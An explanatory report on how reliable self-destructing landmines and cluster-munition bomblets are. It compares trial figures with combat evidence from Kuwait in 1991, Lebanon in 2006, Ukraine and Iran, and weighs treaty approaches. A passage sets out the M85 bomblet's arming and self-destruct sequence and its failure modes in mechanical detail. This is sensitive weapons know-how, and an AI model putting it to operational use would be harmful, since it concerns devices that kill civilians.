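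Crews on a range also have time to check the fuze settings, whereas crews in combat may be tired or frightened and get them wrong. A wrong setting can open a shell so low that the bomblets have no time to arm.

Age may be the hardest condition to reproduce. The M85s in the Norwegian trials were eight or nine years old, while the United States puts the shelf life of many mines at about 30 years. Leon Springer, who ran the US Army's fuze office, told a meeting of experts in 2007 that no test can adequately replace actual ageing.

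When faults affect whole production lots, the number of lots in the sample matters more than the number of mines. To show that fewer than 1% of lots have such a fault, testers need to sample mines from about 300 lots and find no faulty lots.

Outsiders can seldom check any of this because most governments and manufacturers do not publish their test conditions. Checking may be getting harder in the United States. Terrill (2026) reported in August, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the Pentagon is ending public reports on weapons testing and cutting its independent testing office. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money.

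### What acceptance tests are good for

Armies test ammunition mainly to decide whether to accept a lot, keep it in stock or withdraw it, not to predict how many duds a village will find after a war. They fire samples from each lot, always on hard ground and with well-trained crews. Keeping these conditions the same helps because if one lot does much worse than another, the fault is probably in the lot.

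Such tests don't need to be large either, because they are meant to detect big differences. In 1990, American stockpile tests found two lots of artillery bomblets with more than 40% duds. A sample of ten bomblets from such a lot would contain at least one dud more than 99% of the time. The tests can also show that a problem is widespread. According to GAO, more than half of the 133 lots of bomblets for the Army's multiple rocket launcher had dud rates above the 5% goal at the time of the 1991 war.

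According to the testing document, one way to compensate for the lots with 40% duds was to fire more of them. This restores the effect on the enemy but leaves many more duds on the ground. A thousand bomblets with 4% duds produce 960 explosions and leave 40 duds. Getting 960 explosions from a lot with 40% duds takes 1,600 bomblets and leaves 640 duds.

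## Self-destructing mines on the battlefield: Kuwait, 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft scattered self-destructing mines over soft sand, and often no one recorded where they fell. A clearance company later searched part of the ground and counted the mines that remained. This appears to be the largest documented combat test of such mines.

The US armed services told GAO that they had used 117,634 self-destructing mines. All but 864 were Gators, dropped from aircraft, and the Marines fired the rest from howitzers. The Gators landed on Al Jaber airbase in southern Kuwait, along the flanks of American forces, and around culverts and bridges in Iraq where Scud missile launchers might be hidden. No service could show that the mines had killed, damaged or delayed anything on the Iraqi side.

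The total is a reconstruction from incomplete records. *Scatterable Munitions* (Wright, 1993), a study for the US Army War College, gives 92,460 Gators for the same 1,320 bombs, 24,310 fewer than GAO. The difference is exactly the number of anti-personnel mines in the Air Force's bombs, so Wright probably left them out by mistake.

### What the contractor found

After the war, Kuwait hired contractors from several countries to clear its battlefields. Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American company, took a sector of about 3,100 square kilometres around Al Jaber, roughly a seventh of the country. It employed more than 500 people, about 150 of them retired from American military bomb disposal. In a report for the US Army, CMS listed 1,977 unexploded American scatterable mines, as well as almost 118,000 bomblets:

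| Mine | Target | Reported used in the war | Found by CMS | Found as a share of used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gator BLU-91 | Vehicles | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator BLU-92 | People | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| RAAM | Vehicles | 432 | 746 | 173% |
| ADAM | People | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| All | | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

At the official failure rate of one in 10,000, the entire war should have left about 12 such mines, but CMS found about 165 times that many in a single sector.

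The 1.7% is a minimum if both counts are right, because it divides the mines found in one sector by the mines used in the whole war. If only a third of the mines landed in the CMS sector, the failure rate there was 5%. GAO could not get figures for the other sectors or for Iraq. Wright adds that nobody recorded how many duds the troops destroyed before they left, and the Marines noticed that blowing sand kept burying mines that had landed on the surface.

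The Gator figures, like those for RAAM, are strange. Relative to the number used, Gator anti-personnel mines turned up about 13 times as often as the anti-tank mines from the same bombs. Bombs failed to open properly in seven of 58 tests, but this can't explain the difference, because an Air Force bomb holds more than three anti-tank mines for each anti-personnel mine, while CMS found four anti-personnel mines for each anti-tank mine.

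### The Defense Department's objections

In a letter of September 2002, the Department of Defense called the CMS data "questionable". It wrote that GAO had mixed up mines with other unexploded ordnance, and that CMS had misidentified items and confused the names of mine systems. Its best example was RAAM, since CMS could hardly have found 746 duds from 432 mines. It also objected that CMS had reported evidence of mines being used to attack an aircraft, a purpose mines don't serve.

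GAO dropped the aircraft example but kept the count. It replied that the Department had offered no other data and had itself relied on the CMS figures. A 1996 Army study used them to compare the cost of clearing duds with the cost of fitting bomblets with self-destruct fuzes, and the Department passed the results on to Congress in 2000.

There are other reasons to take the count seriously. The head of the Army's mine office visited the operation in November 1992 and thought CMS's techniques, training and records were thorough and accurate. The same office later gave GAO the 99.99% figure for self-destruct reliability. Kuwait paid CMS for the area it cleared, so the company earned nothing extra by finding more mines. However, GAO did not examine the evidence behind the CMS report. It interviewed seven former CMS employees, who stood by their figures but were hardly neutral.

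Nobody has resolved the RAAM anomaly. CMS listed the 746 mines as M75s, a type the Department says its forces did not use in the war, but the CMS report includes photographs of RAAM and ADAM duds. American forces may have fired more artillery mines than they reported. Wright wrote in 1993 that they had fired none, but by 2002 the Marines were reporting 432 of each type, and the Army was still unsure whether it had laid two more minefields. For ADAM, a failure rate of 43% would be far higher than in any of the tests, which also suggests unreported use or mines recorded under the wrong name.

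If CMS confused one type of American mine with another, the total of 1,977 does not change. For example, if all 746 "RAAM" mines were actually anti-tank Gators, the failure rate for those Gators would be about 1.1% instead of 0.2%, which is more consistent with the 3.1% for the anti-personnel type. The total would be too high only if CMS had mistaken bomblets or foreign mines for American mines.

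Without the RAAM and ADAM mines, the count still includes 1,046 Gators, which is 0.9% of those dropped and about 90 times the official failure rate. For the true total to be 12, CMS would have had to misidentify more than 99% of its finds. Some of the Department's own experts suggested that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported, but that would not explain much of the discrepancy either. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, it would take almost 20 million mines to leave 1,977 duds. The United States had about 19 million mines of all kinds in 1990 and took about 2 million self-destructing ones to the Gulf.

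### Intact mines and live mines

CMS's teams sensibly treated all 1,977 mines as dangerous, but GAO does not report how many still had a working fuze.

Many of the Gators in the CMS sector may never have armed. In the Gator tests that GAO describes, 99% of the mines survived the landing. Of those, 97% of the anti-tank mines and 95% of the anti-personnel mines armed themselves. At these rates, the Gators dropped in 1991 would have left about 4,000 mines that landed intact but never armed. If mines that never arm also don't self-destruct, they could account for all 1,046 Gators in the sector, even if the timer worked in every armed mine.

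This seems a better defence of the mines than the one in the Department's letter, but then the official 99.99% figure can apply only to mines that arm. The tests imply that about 3.4% of all Gators that leave the aircraft would end up on the ground intact and unarmed, and clearance teams also have to find and destroy those.

The Volcano test gives a rough idea of how many of the mines in Kuwait might have been live. GAO describes 25 duds from that test, one of them hazardous. The same ratio in Kuwait would mean about 80 live mines among the 1,977, or one for every 1,500 mines used in the war. An estimate that rests on one mine could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, it is fairly close to the official figure Wright cites in 1993, a supposed 1 in 1,000 chance that a mine would remain live after its self-destruct time.

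The distinction between live mines and malfunctions in general also accounts for most of the disagreement between the American figures:

| Source of the figure | Rate | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army's mine office, 2002 | 0.01% | Failures to self-destruct, based on tests that counted live mines |
| Official figure in 1993 | 0.1% | Live mines after the self-destruct time |
| Volcano test, hazardous duds | 0.2% | Live mines |
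| CMS in Kuwait | at least 1.7% | Unexploded mines, live or not |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2 to 5% | Mines that fail to self-destruct as intended, live or not |
| Army study of RAAM, 2000 | over 7% (short timer), over 10% (long timer) | Duds, live or not |
| Volcano test, all failures | 11.7% | Any malfunction, including mines that explode early |

The rates for live mines are all 0.2% or less, while those for unexploded mines or malfunctions of any kind run from 1.7% to almost 12%. The Kuwait figure is near the bottom of the second range, so it isn't an outlier. It looks shockingly high mainly in comparison with the 0.01% figure, which GAO applied to every mine used. GAO had some reason to do so, because the Department presented 0.01% as the reliability of its mines without limiting it to mines that arm.

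The Volcano figure for live mines may be too low, because GAO explains only 32 of the 66 failures. Other tests found faulty timers. The Department gave GAO no pre-war test records for Gator, RAAM or ADAM, but its post-war records show reliability problems in eight self-destructing systems. One of them, a small hand-placed munition called SLAM, failed to destroy itself at the selected time. The military suspended its use during the investigation and warned soldiers never to approach an M2 SLAM once it was armed.

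### Late explosions and unrecorded minefields

After the 22-day wait that allows for late timers, disposal teams normally blow up Gator duds in place from a distance. But former CMS staff told GAO that what they took to be Gator duds had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, too late for the wait to have protected anyone. They guessed that the desert heat was responsible.

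By then, the longest timer and every battery should have run out. If the staff were right about the heat, it must have set off the detonator or the explosive without current from the battery, so a mine with a flat battery may still be dangerous. This evidence is weak because the witnesses were recalling events from about ten years earlier, gave no number, and were not certain that the objects were Gators.

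The services attributed none of their 1,364 casualties in the war to American mines, and Wright found no sign that unexploded Gators had hurt anyone. This is consistent with there having been few live mines but does not establish it, because mines of unidentified type caused 46 of the casualties, and some records list the same object as a mine in one place and a bomblet in another.

American commanders were nevertheless reluctant to use mines on ground that their own troops might have to cross, and a joint report on the lessons of the war says that they "were afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" for that reason. Unexpectedly high dud rates contributed to this fear, but poor record-keeping seems to have mattered at least as much. According to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units later drove through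 minefields they had not known about. A Defense Department fact sheet described the mines' positions and timer settings as "next to impossible to obtain" and pass on to ground commanders.

A self-destruct timer is much less useful to troops who don't know when it started. A commander who comes across Gators and has no record of them must assume that they could have the 15-day setting, even if a pilot chose four hours and dropped them the day before. The unit then has to wait two weeks or find another route, even though the timers may have worked perfectly. Reports after the war recommended better records and marking, and proposed a way to switch scatterable mines off and on again so that friendly troops could pass through.

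### Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine may since have provided a test of similar size. By January 2023 the United States had sent it about 10,200 RAAM shells, according to Army Recognition, a defence news site. Each shell carries nine mines, for a total of about 92,000. If Ukraine fired them all, there would be about nine duds at the official rate of 0.01%, but between 6,400 and 9,200 at the rates in the Army's 2000 study. Even a rough survey of a few minefields could show which estimate is closer, but nobody seems to have published one.

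The public evidence is mostly anecdotal. The Kyiv Post identified an intact American RAAM mine in the hands of a Russian military blogger, but without knowing when it landed, we can't tell whether its timer had failed or was still running. A Human Rights Watch photograph from the Kharkiv region in March 2022 shows Russian POM-3 mines that "failed to deploy". Their timers may never have started, so they are evidence about the delivery system, not about self-destruction or self-neutralization.

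In March 2026, US forces apparently used Gators in combat for the first time since 1991. Four munitions experts identified anti-tank Gators in pictures from a village near Shiraz in southern Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). The village is about two kilometres from the reported entrance to an underground missile base, so the mines may have been meant to stop mobile launchers from moving in and out. US Central Command declined to comment, but The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) identified a Gator dispenser under an F-16 in photographs the command had released. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, thought it unlikely but possible that Iran had planted real or dummy mines for propaganda.

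Iran's state news agency reported at least one death. A Canadian journalist travelling with Iranian officials saw four mines in the village, and witnesses told him that a 31-year-old father had been killed. A Gator with the 15-day setting is supposed to be live for most of that time, and moving it can set it off, so neither the death nor the intact mines show that a self-destruct mechanism failed.

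Calculating a failure rate for Iran would require the number of mines dropped, the dates, the timer settings, and a count of the mines that remained afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), an April 3 letter to the US defense secretary, asked for the dates, places, types of mine, and precautions against malfunction, but not for the number dropped or the timer settings.

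## Cluster munitions with self-destruct fuzes: trials against combat

A bomblet is meant to explode when it lands, so its self-destruct fuze acts a few seconds later, rather than after hours or days as in a mine. The best-documented example is the M85, the Israeli artillery bomblet from the Norwegian cement mixer tests. Israel Military Industries (IMI) developed it because American bomblets left so many duds, and had made more than 60 million by 2002, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. Many military experts considered it one of the most reliable bomblets. In trials, 1 to 2% of M85s failed to explode, but about 10% failed when Israel fired them in southern Lebanon in 2006.

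### One arming sequence for both fuzes

An M85 weighs about 300 grams. The shells that Israel fired in Lebanon held 49 each, stacked so that the fuze of one bomblet sat in the hollow base of the next. King and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. Some 400 to 600 metres above the ground, a time fuze in the shell's nose lights a small charge that pushes the bomblets out of the back. The shell is spinning, so most of them fly outwards, and each keeps spinning.
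2. The spin pulls a spring-loaded pin out of the way of a slide that carries the detonator.
3. A ribbon on top of the bomblet unfurls. Its drag points the bomblet downwards and unscrews the striker, whose tip has also been holding the slide in place.
4. The slide moves sideways until the detonator is beneath the striker, and the bomblet is armed. The same movement drives a small firing pin into the slide and lights a slow-burning powder, the self-destruct delay.
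5. On impact, the striker falls onto the detonator, which sets off the main charge.
6. If it does not, the delay should fire the detonator 15 seconds after it was lit, normally 5 to 7 seconds after the bomblet lands.

The back-up therefore works only in a bomblet that has already armed. The slide must start moving before the delay can light, and it must move all the way to bring the detonator into line. The designers presumably did this for safety, because a delay that could fire an unarmed bomblet might also fire it inside the gun.

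King and colleagues count at least 20 faults that can occur before a bomblet is armed. For example, as the bomblets leave the shell, one that comes free tilts outwards while its neighbour is still in the stack, and the edge of one scrapes across the fuze of the other. This can crimp the slot in which the slide moves, and the slide, at only 4.5 grams, is too light to push past the bent metal. The slide also can't move if the ribbon tears off or stays folded, because the striker never unscrews. Bomblets also collide in the air, or explode early and hit others with fragments. In all these cases the impact fuze and the self-destruct fuze fail together.

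Even in an armed M85, the striker and the self-destruct delay act on the same detonator. If that detonator is dead, neither can set off the bomblet.

In the Norwegian trial of 2006, where 95 of the 104 duds had never armed, the self-destruct back-up made little difference. Without it, 1.38% of the bomblets would have become duds instead of 1.11%. A self-destruct fuze that never failed would have lowered the rate only to 1.01%, slightly above the 1% that Norway allowed.

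### Trial results from Norway and Britain

The failure rates below are the share of bomblets that neither exploded on impact nor destroyed themselves:

| Trial | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British acceptance tests of three new lots | 2,940 | 22 | 0.7% |
| British stockpile, fired in Norway in 2005 | 8,575 | 197 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian stockpile, 2006, lower firing charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.9% |
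| Norwegian stockpile, 2006, higher firing charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.5% |

British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, the Ministry of Defence's figure from acceptance tests of new lots. The ministry later pooled those tests with the 2005 firing of stockpiled shells and gave a rate of 1.9%. Pooling makes little sense because an army at war fires shells from its stockpile, and those had failed three times as often as the new lots.

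A freedom of information request made the 2.3% failure rate public, and the Norwegian press then learned that an earlier test of Norway's own stockpile had produced a rate of 2.04%. Norway's government had believed for years that the rate for its bomblets was below 1%. Its defence minister ordered the larger 2006 trial to determine the actual rate.

By then Britain had fired 102,802 M85s in combat in Iraq, mostly around Basra. At a dud rate of 0.74%, they would have left about 760 duds. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there, remembered two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which would mean a dud rate of 4 to 8%, or 4,000 to 8,000 duds in total. These figures rest on his recollection because nobody recorded the clearance systematically, though a Danish clearance organisation also reported finding many M85s.

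### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

The 2007 study by King, Dullum and Østern came from a British bomb disposal consultancy, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and Norwegian People's Aid. Israel had not released the numbers or positions of its strikes, so the researchers reconstructed them on the ground. The UN-backed coordination centre in southern Lebanon had recorded 943 cluster munition strikes. At 107 of them, clearance teams had reported either M85s or an Israeli bomblet with the same body but no self-destruct fuze. The researchers confirmed M85s at 19 sites and studied six in detail. A specially trained team searched four of those six on the surface and to a depth of 20 centimetres.

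To estimate how many bomblets had come down, the team looked for empty shells and their craters, base parts, and the plates that push the bomblets out. They then multiplied the number of shells by 49. This gave a usable result at three sites:

| Site | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBU 804, near Aytarun | at most 4 | 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805, near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
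| CBU 601 Alpha, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The well-known estimate of a dud rate of about 10% rests on 42 duds from eight shells. The first site probably had only three shells, which would raise the rate there to 13%. At the second site, one dud may have come from another shell that hit the ground unopened, and excluding that dud lowers the rate there to 10.9%.

A bigger concern is that a strike without duds would have been left off the list of sites. This raises the estimated failure rate, but not nearly enough to turn 1% into 10%. If 1% of M85s failed, 61% of shells would leave no duds, and the rest would have an average failure rate of about 2.6%. The researchers could also have missed some shells, but about 86 would have had to fall on the three sites for 42 duds to amount to 1%, and they found traces of eight.

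The average dud rate for all of Lebanon may still have been lower than 10%. King and colleagues did not try to calculate it, and they could not establish the number of shells at their other three sites. At a seventh site, the clearance organisation Mines Advisory Group estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3% after a brief visit, but expected a full search to find more duds.

The researchers had an interest in the result, since Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while the country was promoting a treaty against cluster munitions, and Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for one. However, one of their main choices made the M85 look better. They left out every shell that had opened too low or hit the ground closed, because the bomblets had not caused those failures. At Bafliyah, three such shells had left villagers with 43 more duds, out of 147 bomblets. Including these shells would have doubled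 the site's failure rate to 25%.

About half of the duds from shells that opened normally were armed, so roughly 5% of the bomblets were armed duds. IMI's figure of 0.06% is about one eightieth of that, and it looks low even compared with other trials. The Norwegian trial left 0.1% armed duds, which could be due to chance if the true rate were 0.06%. The British acceptance tests left six armed duds out of 2,940 bomblets, or 0.2%. At a true rate of 0.06%, a test of that size would leave six or more only about 1% of the time.

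In April 2007, a buried M85 killed a woman working in her garden in the village of Aynata. It should have self-destructed seconds after it landed the previous summer. Armed M85s are also harder to clear than the older American types. Disposal teams can often make an American dud safe by pushing its slide back in, but the M85's slide locks once it is fully out.

### Why combat was worse

The Norwegian trial suggests that the firing charge is one reason. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more force on the bomblets as they leave it. Failures became more common above about 160 revolutions per second. Israel has guns with longer barrels that can take a larger charge than the trial used. King and colleagues estimate that shells fired this way would still be spinning at more than 200 revolutions per second when they open, but they did not know which charges Israel had used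 in Lebanon. In Norway, the failure rate was only about half a percentage point higher with the larger charge than with the smaller one, so spin would have to cause many more failures at higher speeds to explain most of the gap between trials and combat.

Soft ground and vegetation can cushion the impact or catch the ribbons, but they explain less of the failures at these three sites, where the ground was mostly hard and stony. King and colleagues call the conditions in Lebanon favourable and expect worse results from badly stored bomblets that fall into mud.

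The Israeli crews were also less likely to make errors, such as setting a time fuze wrongly, than crews in most combat, because they were on home territory and not under enemy artillery fire. The study excluded the worst errors, but it might have counted a shell that opened somewhat too low, at 150 metres for example, as normal.

The M85s in Lebanon dated from 1990, so they were about 16 years old, compared with eight or nine for those in the Norwegian trial. King and colleagues doubted that age made a significant difference, but the types of dud suggest that age, or some other fault in the explosive parts, mattered more than they thought. Unarmed duds were about five times as common in Lebanon as in Norway (about 5% of bomblets, compared with 1%), but armed duds were about fifty times as common (about 5%, compared with 0.1%).

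A crimped fuze or a torn ribbon leaves a bomblet unarmed, so neither can explain most of this increase. A soft landing can explain why the striker failed, but the delay should have fired the detonator anyway. In some duds, the delay had burned but the bomblet had not exploded. Either the delay went out too early, the detonator was faulty, or the detonator fired without setting off the main charge. All these parts contain chemicals that can deteriorate, and Leon Springer of the US Army's fuze office singles out burning delays as very sensitive to age.

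The trials gave little warning of this because so few bomblets needed the back-up self-destruct mechanism. In Norway, 35 bomblets needed it, and it failed in nine of them. According to the British ministry, the manufacturer's trials had shown that 97% of armed bomblets would have a working self-destruct mechanism. If that had been true of the 35, the chance of nine or more failures would have been less than one in 100,000.

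Both results could still be right. A bomblet that arms, hits hard gravel and does not explode quite likely has a bad detonator, which also stops the self-destruct fuze from working. If the manufacturer tested the delay in bomblets without defects, it would have found far fewer failures. The same reasoning suggests that the self-destruct fuze does better than 74% in mud, where the striker often fails although the detonator is fine.

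### How much the self-destruct fuze helped

The M85 left fewer duds than bomblets without a self-destruct fuze. The coordination centre in Lebanon considered 25% a realistic failure rate for all the bomblets Israel fired, most of which were American M42s, M46s and M77s. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* estimates a rate of at least 20% for the M42 and M46. Even if 10% of M85s fail, they leave at most half as many duds for the same number of bomblets fired.

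King and colleagues could not say how much of the difference was due to the self-destruct fuze, because the M85 was also newer and better made. Their figures are consistent with a large effect or a very small one. The fuze may have worked as often in Lebanon as in the Norwegian trial, about three times in four. If so, the 5% of bomblets that became armed duds were the quarter of cases in which it failed. Without it, about 19% would have become armed duds, and the total failure rate, including unarmed duds, would have been about 24%, similar to that of the American types. But if most of the armed duds had faulty detonators, the fuze may have prevented very few duds, and the M85 would have been more reliable for other reasons.

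The Israeli bomblet with the same body but no self-destruct fuze would have been a much better comparison. The researchers confirmed its presence at 11 sites but published no failure rate for it.

Ynetnews reported that Israeli officials blamed the duds of 2006 on old or badly designed bombs and said Israel had begun switching to the M85, for which IMI still claimed a dud rate of less than 1%. King and colleagues asked IMI and other Israeli sources about the bomblet without self-destruct, but nobody answered. Switzerland, which had its own version of the M85, argued that technical changes made its version different from the bomblets in Lebanon. The researchers replied that such small changes would not affect most causes of failure.

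### Back-ups in parallel

American engineers had the same problem. Amabile and Hartranft (2010), in *High Reliability Fuzing Architecture for Cluster Munitions*, reported that adding self-destruct fuzes to existing US bomblets had not brought the share of duds below 1%. A later presentation from the same Army research centre, ARDEC's *Cluster Munition Replacement Technologies (CMRT) S&T Concepts*, explains that the self-destruct function was "in series" with the main fuze, so it worked only if the same earlier steps succeeded.

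A failure to arm is thus a shared-cause failure, which back-up ways to explode do not prevent. If a bomblet has three independent ways to explode and each fails 10% of the time, all three would fail in only one armed bomblet in 1,000. But if 1% of bomblets never arm, about 1.1% of the total would still be duds. This is why Amabile and Hartranft, who aimed for less than 0.25% duds, wanted separate, parallel ways to arm the bomblet, sense the target and supply power. They also noted that a fuze with several ways to arm may need extra safety devices to prevent it from arming too early.

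The US Army's new shell, the XM1208, has more back-ups than the M85. According to Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025), it releases nine M99 submunitions, which arm as they fall and explode about 1.5 metres above the ground. The proximity fuze has four back-ups, which are an impact fuze, a burning delay and two electronic fuzes. A ribbon points each submunition downwards. The published description does not establish whether a torn ribbon or another arming failure would disable the proximity fuze and all four back-ups.

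The Israeli company IMI originally developed the shell as the M999, and the defence company Elbit stopped production after taking IMI over in 2018. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) revealed that the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract in September 2025 with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, to make the American version. The design goal is a dud rate below 1%. Tomer did not respond to The Intercept's questions. An Army spokesman said that the shell had passed all required tests and complied with the Defense Department's cluster munition policy.

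It is unclear what that compliance means. ARDEC's summary of the 2008 version of the policy gives the limit as 1% unexploded submunitions "after arming", whereas Amabile and Hartranft wrote "after expulsion". The U.S. Army's *C-DAEM program maximizes industry innovation to expedite capability to the warfighter* refers to submunitions that fail to function, with neither qualifier. If only armed bomblets count, the M85 in the Norwegian trial had a failure rate of 0.1% and would have passed easily.

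The rates that makers and armies give, or that trials produced, are far from the rates in the field:

| Bomblet | Claims and trials | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M42 and M46, no self-destruct | 3 to 14% in tests | at least 20% (Norwegian People's Aid) |
| M85 | 0.06% armed duds (IMI); 0.7 to 2.3% of all bomblets in trials | about 10% at three sites in Lebanon |
| M99, in the XM1208 and M999 | below 1% (design goal) | no public figure |

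When Norwegian People's Aid re-released the study by King and colleagues in September 2025, it rejected claims that newer self-destruct mechanisms had solved the problem and said that no submunition could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. The M85's record supports this for bomblets with similar mechanical fuzes. It is weaker evidence about the M99, which has electronic fuzes and does not need to hit the ground to explode. A shell of M99s carries nine submunitions instead of 49, so even at a 10% failure rate it would leave about one dud, compared with about five from a shell of M85s. The Army is looking for manufacturers that can make up to 30,000 shells a year. That many shells would hold 270,000 submunitions and, if all were fired, leave 2,700 duds at a 1% failure rate or 27,000 at 10%.

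Israel may already have used the M99 in combat. Photographs from southern Lebanon, first published by The Guardian in November 2025, show the remains of an M999 shell, which OSMP lists based on an identification by munitions analysts. Another photograph shows part of a Ra'am Eitan, an Israeli cluster missile whose markings suggest that it dates from 2017. Researchers for the annual Cluster Munition Monitor could not independently verify the allegations of Israeli use since 2023, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). An empty shell does not show how many of its nine submunitions exploded. Finding out would require a search of the ground around it, like the one the Norwegian team carried out near Aytarun.

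## What governments concluded for mines and cluster munitions

Governments have reached three different conclusions about weapons designed to disable themselves. The 1996 Amended Protocol II allows scatterable anti-personnel mines if few enough of them remain active after their timers and batteries should have disabled them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans almost all cluster munitions, including those that destroy themselves, unless they meet four other conditions.

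### A limit, a ban and five conditions

The CCW works by consensus, so the states that relied most on mines could block anything stricter than the limits of 1996. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them by inviting governments in October 1996 to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban, which 122 of them did. Members promise never to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land, and they cannot attach reservations.

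During the negotiations, the United States tried and failed to get an exception for mines that self-destruct and self-deactivate (Human Rights Watch, 2020). Human Rights Watch objects to such mines because they are no better than other mines at distinguishing civilians from soldiers. This objection applies even if the timer never fails, because a mine set to self-destruct after four hours can still kill a child before then.

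The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. A member that owned the US Air Force's Gator dispenser could keep the 72 anti-vehicle mines in it but would have to give up the other 22.

The authors of the Convention on Cluster Munitions did allow an exception, but a narrow one. Article 2, which GICHD's *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2016) reproduces, exempts a weapon only if it meets five conditions together. The Israeli M85 bomblet fails all of them, and the M99, the submunition in the US Army's new XM1208 shell, fails at least one:

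| Condition | Shell with M85s | XM1208 with M99s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | No (49) | Yes (nine) |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No (about 0.3 kg) | Almost certainly not |
| Each is designed to detect and attack a single target | No | No, it explodes at a set height |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | No, it has a burning delay | Possibly |
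| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | No | Not publicly described |

Nine submunitions of more than 4 kg would weigh over 36 kg, and a whole 155 mm shell weighs only about 45 kg. The few weapons that qualify include BONUS and SMArt 155, artillery shells that each release two submunitions to search for vehicles.

The definition limits the number of submunitions rather than their failure rate, so an exempt weapon can leave at most nine duds even if every submunition fails. Its conditions are also much easier to check than a failure rate. An engineer can take one shell apart, count and weigh the submunitions, and look for the electronics, whereas showing that fewer than one mine in 1,000 stays live takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. However, finding a self-destruct mechanism does not show that it will work.

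Some states gave up self-destructing weapons to join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. France's F.1 artillery shell carried 63 bomblets, each weighing 244 grams and fitted with a self-destruct mechanism. France withdrew the shell from service in connection with signing the Convention and said it would destroy its stock, according to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009).

### Rate against number

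The case for a reliability limit is strongest for mines. If an army lays 1,000 anti-personnel mines without timers or batteries, all of them may stay live for years. Under the 1996 limits, at most one should still work after 120 days. Even if 50 still worked, that would be 95% fewer live mines. Bomblets offer less room for improvement because most explode on landing. In Lebanon, the dud rate was about 10% for M85s at three sites, compared with roughly 25% for all the bomblets Israel fired.

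A limit can also attract states that would not accept a ban. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*) lists China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States as parties to Amended Protocol II. None of the seven has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. If these states obey the limit, it might save more people than a ban that does not apply to them.

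This argument leaves out the ban's influence on states that never joined. According to Global Rift, even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years. Under the ban, 94 countries have also finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total.

Critics of reliability limits also worry that armies will use more of a weapon they believe to be safe. If a new fuze halves the failure rate and the army fires twice as many shells, the number of duds stays the same. The evidence that armies do this is mostly indirect. In 2024 the United States made an exception to its ban on exporting anti-personnel mines for types that self-destruct, so the mechanism at least made the exports easier to justify. But Ukraine's need for mines was the main reason, and it is hard to know whether the United States would still have sent them if it had owned only mines without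 timers.

The strongest objection is that even a low failure rate leaves many duds when enough submunitions are used. When Norwegian People's Aid re-released the study by King and colleagues in 2025, it estimated that a 1% failure rate for all the cluster munitions used in southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left roughly 40,000 duds. That number equals about 30% of the unexploded submunitions that clearance teams destroyed worldwide in 2024, based on the total in Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* (2025).

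Supporters of a limit can use the same estimate. It implies that about 4 million submunitions fell on Lebanon, which at a failure rate of 25% would leave a million duds. A failure rate of 1% would have left 96% fewer. But the M85, which was supposed to fail about 1% of the time, failed roughly ten times as often.

Norwegian People's Aid also applies its comparison of ordinary and cluster weapons to ATACMS, an American missile. At the same failure rate, one missile with 950 submunitions leaves as many duds as 950 missiles with a single warhead each. The comparison is a bit unfair to the cluster missile, since a commander might need several ordinary missiles to cover the same area, but is unlikely to need 950.

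A reliability limit therefore makes more sense for mines than for bomblets. A timer removes most of a minefield even if it works much less often than the manufacturer promises. A bomblet's self-destruct fuze is needed only for the minority that did not explode, and armies use so many bomblets that even a small percentage of duds is a large number.

### Deferral and annual reports

Belarus, China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine used the nine-year deferral of Amended Protocol II's rules on self-destruction and self-deactivation. Belarus postponed the rules only for mines laid by hand outside fenced areas, while the other four also postponed them for scatterable mines. China, Pakistan and Russia also postponed a requirement that clearance teams be able to detect the mines. Hungary declined the deferral and promised to follow the rules even before the Protocol entered into force.

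All deferrals ended in December 2007, so states that joined late got less time. Russia was not bound until September 2005, which left it 27 months. Since the deferrals ended, it has formally had to meet the same limits as everyone else. Its PFM-1S scatterable mine seems unlikely to meet them, because it has no battery to run down and its self-destruct mechanism alone would have to work in 999 cases out of 1,000.

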